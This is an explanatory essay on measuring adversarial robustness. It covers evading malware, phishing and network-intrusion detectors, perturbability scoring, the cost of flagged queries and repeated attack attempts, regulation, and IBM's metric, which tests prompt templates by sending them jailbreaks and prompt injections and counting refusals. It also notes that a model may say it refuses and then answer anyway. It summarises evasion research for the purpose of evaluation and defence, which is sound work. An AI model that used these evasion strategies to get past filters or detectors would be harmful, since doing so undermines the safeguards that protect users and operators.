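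Evasion is still possible under these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues automated the transfer of code between programs and used it to disguise Android malware. In experiments with a dataset of about 170,000 apps, their method evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. *Raze to the ground* (2023) reports evading leading research detectors with only 30 queries by changing a phishing page's code without altering how the page worked or looked.

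For network traffic, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Problem-Space Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, rate how easily an attacker can change each feature. The score has five components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Whether a change would break the connection or the attack | 0 if it would, otherwise 1 |
| Number of possible values | 0 for one value, 0.5 for two, rising to 1 at 255 |
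| Number of strongly correlated features | 1 for none, falling to 0.5 for ten or more |
| The attacker's access to the feature | 0 for none, 0.5 for indirect access through several others, otherwise 1 |
| Whether a change requires altering the whole flow | 0.5 if it does, otherwise 1 |

The Perturb-ability Score is the geometric mean:

PS = (PS₁ · PS₂ · PS₃ · PS₄ · PS₅)^(1/5)

A single zero therefore makes the whole score zero. For example, a feature that is an average over the whole flow and has four correlated features, but no other restrictions, has components of 1, 1, 0.8, 1 and 0.5. Its score is the fifth root of their product, 0.4^(1/5), or 0.83. Scores are either 0, which means the feature can't be changed, or at least 0.57, so a feature that scores 0.6 can be changed but is close to the hardest to change on this scale.

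In one public dataset, 26 of 47 features scored 0, and 17 scored at least 0.87, the threshold for "high". In another, 38 of 88 features scored 0 and 31 scored high. Detectors that used only the features with a score of 0 still had accuracies above 90%, which makes removing the easily changed features an attractive defence. But the scores come from rules about features that may not fit every attacker. The rules treat most traffic from the server back to the client as hard or impossible for an attacker to reach, although a botnet's operator may control both ends. Hartl and colleagues allowed for this in their distance score for intrusion detectors.

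The usual budget can also be too strict. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that network traffic doesn't have to look unchanged to a person, so an attacker can change a feature a lot as long as the attack still works. A small norm-bounded budget therefore leaves out changes that an attacker could make, and it also includes some that no attacker could. The score may be too low or too high for the real system, and making the attack stronger doesn't correct either error.

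The system may also have changed since the test. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring models that change over time. After a model is retrained, its score needs to be measured again.

### What a query costs

Researchers usually count a black-box attacker's queries and treat them all as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that a filter for malware or explicit pictures reacts differently when it catches something. Uploading a harmless picture costs almost nothing, but a flagged one may cost the attacker her account. They propose this measure:

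cost = (all queries · basic cost) + (flagged queries · extra cost of being flagged)

Many attacks repeatedly look for the point between a flagged image and a harmless one where the label changes. With 1,000 possible positions, a binary search halves the range each time and needs about 10 queries, of which roughly half land on the flagged side. Starting from the harmless end and moving one position at a time takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise takes large steps until the first flag, then small steps within the last interval. If an ordinary query costs 1, the highest costs are roughly:

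| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost if a flag costs 10 | If 100 | If 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 5 | 60 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Large steps, then small | 63 | 2 | 83 | 263 | 2,063 |
| One position at a time | 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

Each search is the most efficient under one of the three penalties for being flagged, so an attacker's best choice depends on how the system responds to a flag.

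In ImageNet tests that treated an image's original class as forbidden content, every existing attack tested had at least half of its queries flagged. The most efficient, RayS, typically needed 328 queries to find a change of 8/255, and 244 of them were flagged. If a website closed an account after ten flags, that attack would require 25 accounts.

Debenedetti and colleagues then adapted RayS to avoid flags and tried it on a commercial detector of explicit images. The adaptation cut the number of flagged queries needed for a typical change of 32/255 from 172 to 79. The changes were noticeable but left the pictures explicit. The company charged the same for every query and didn't punish flagged ones, so the test doesn't show whether the attack would have worked against a real website's countermeasures.

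Avoiding flags can take far more queries. For ℓ2 changes, their stealthiest attack reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. That helps the attacker only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for them as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) presents an attack that can adjust to however much worse a flagged query is.

Attacks also take people's time. In a 2021 contest, participants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, and the organisers ranked successful teams by how few queries they used. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished on day 42. Third place went to one person, who used 608 and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team used 9,982, probably through automation that required little work. The winners had waited to see how their rivals did, so the difference in effort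 was smaller than the dates suggest. Even so, a ranking by queries would mislead an attacker who is short of time and can query freely.

### When one success is enough

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, report that two adaptive attacks succeeded only 4.2% of the time against their intrusion detector, and they caution that this isn't a formal guarantee. A success rate of about 5% sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

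1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 5%, 20 attempts give a 64% chance. With the 4.2% from the AMDS test, the chance is 58%.

The assumption of independence makes a large difference. Suppose the 5% means that the attack always works on one input in 20 and never on the others. Repeating it on the same input then doesn't help, so the chance of success is still 5% after 20 attempts. If instead half of the inputs are impossible to disguise and each attempt on the other half succeeds 10% of the time, the average is again 5% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts on a random input succeeds is 44%.

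Standard robustness tests already try many changes to each input, so repeating the attack on the same input is likely to add little. An attacker gains more by trying many different inputs. If 5% of phishing pages get past a classifier, a phisher with 1,000 of them can expect about 50 to get through, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

Attempts also affect each other in use. An attacker who sees the result can learn from it, which raises her chances, while a defender who notices failed attempts can lock her out. If every failure has a probability b of ending her access for good, her chance of ever succeeding is:

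p / (p + (1 − p) · b)

When p is 5%, this gives about 10% if half of the failures lead to a ban, and about 34% if one in ten does. Two companies could therefore run the same classifier with the same robust accuracy and face very different risks because one closes accounts faster.

### The EU, NIST and a product score

Regulators and customers want evidence of robustness. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't set a minimum score. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

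The Act encourages the development of benchmarks and ways to measure these levels. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found that standardised, widely applicable and meaningful methods were still missing. They prefer minimum distances to accuracy at one budget, because the latter doesn't show how far each input is from an error.

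Their own experiments show that such a measurement would be hard to prescribe. They used the result of an attack and a CLEVER score as upper and lower estimates of the true distance, but CLEVER performed worse than they had hoped. Several attacks in ART, the public library, were also poorly suited to finding small distances, so a company could follow a popular tool's instructions in good faith and still submit a misleading number.

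In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks provides shared terms, for example for how much access an attacker has. Buyers and suppliers can use these terms to specify a threat model in a contract, but the taxonomy doesn't include a minimum acceptable score.

Some companies already sell a robustness score. IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025) rates prompt templates, the reusable instructions a business gives a language model, from 0 to 1. The software sends the model a set of jailbreaks and prompt injections (text meant to override the model's instructions), searches the answers for phrases that indicate a refusal, and gives a higher score for more refusals.

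IBM describes the result as a lower bound on actual robustness, because a model may refuse a request in words that aren't on the list. But it is a lower bound only if every detected refusal is genuine, and a model might apologise, say it can't help and then answer anyway. The bound also applies only to the attacks in the set, which IBM says need regular updates.

The metric measures only how the model responds to attacks, so a template that tells the model to refuse everything could score 1.0 and be useless, like the classifier that always answers "cat". The score also varies from run to run. IBM calls the differences slight and requires at least 50 responses for each variable in a template. If a score of 0.90 were the share of refusals among 50 independent responses, its margin of error would be about ±0.08.

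### For and against a required score

The best argument for requiring a score is that without one, buyers often have only the supplier's assurance that its product is secure. Scores from the same test let a buyer compare products, which she can't do with assurances alone. An auditor can repeat the test, and the operator can run it on every new version and investigate if accuracy under attack falls from 60% to 20%. The score can be useful in these ways even if it doesn't predict the number of real incidents.

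Once a contract or law sets a pass mark, though, suppliers have a reason to tune their products to the test. If they can choose the attack, they can pick a weak one. In Rajhans and Khawarey's study, the phishing detector got a higher Robustness Index under a faulty run of PGD than under a one-step attack. With a pass mark between the two scores, the detector would have passed under the faulty run and failed under the one-step attack.

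Even when the test is run honestly, a supplier can raise its score by testing many versions of a classifier and submitting the best one. Suppose a supplier trains 20 versions, all with a robust accuracy of 50%, and tests each on 500 inputs. The standard error is 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best version will score about 54% on average. Retesting that version on a fresh set of inputs would remove the advantage.

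A required score is easier to defend if the buyer or an independent tester runs the evaluation, keeps some of the inputs and attacks secret, and pays for an adaptive attack on the particular product. The requirement should state which changes an attacker can feasibly make and how many flagged attempts the attacker can make, and should set a minimum clean accuracy so that a product can't pass by refusing everything. Failing the test can then justify rejecting a product, and is stronger evidence than passing, because a feasible attack that works in the test is likely to work in use unless another part of the system stops it.
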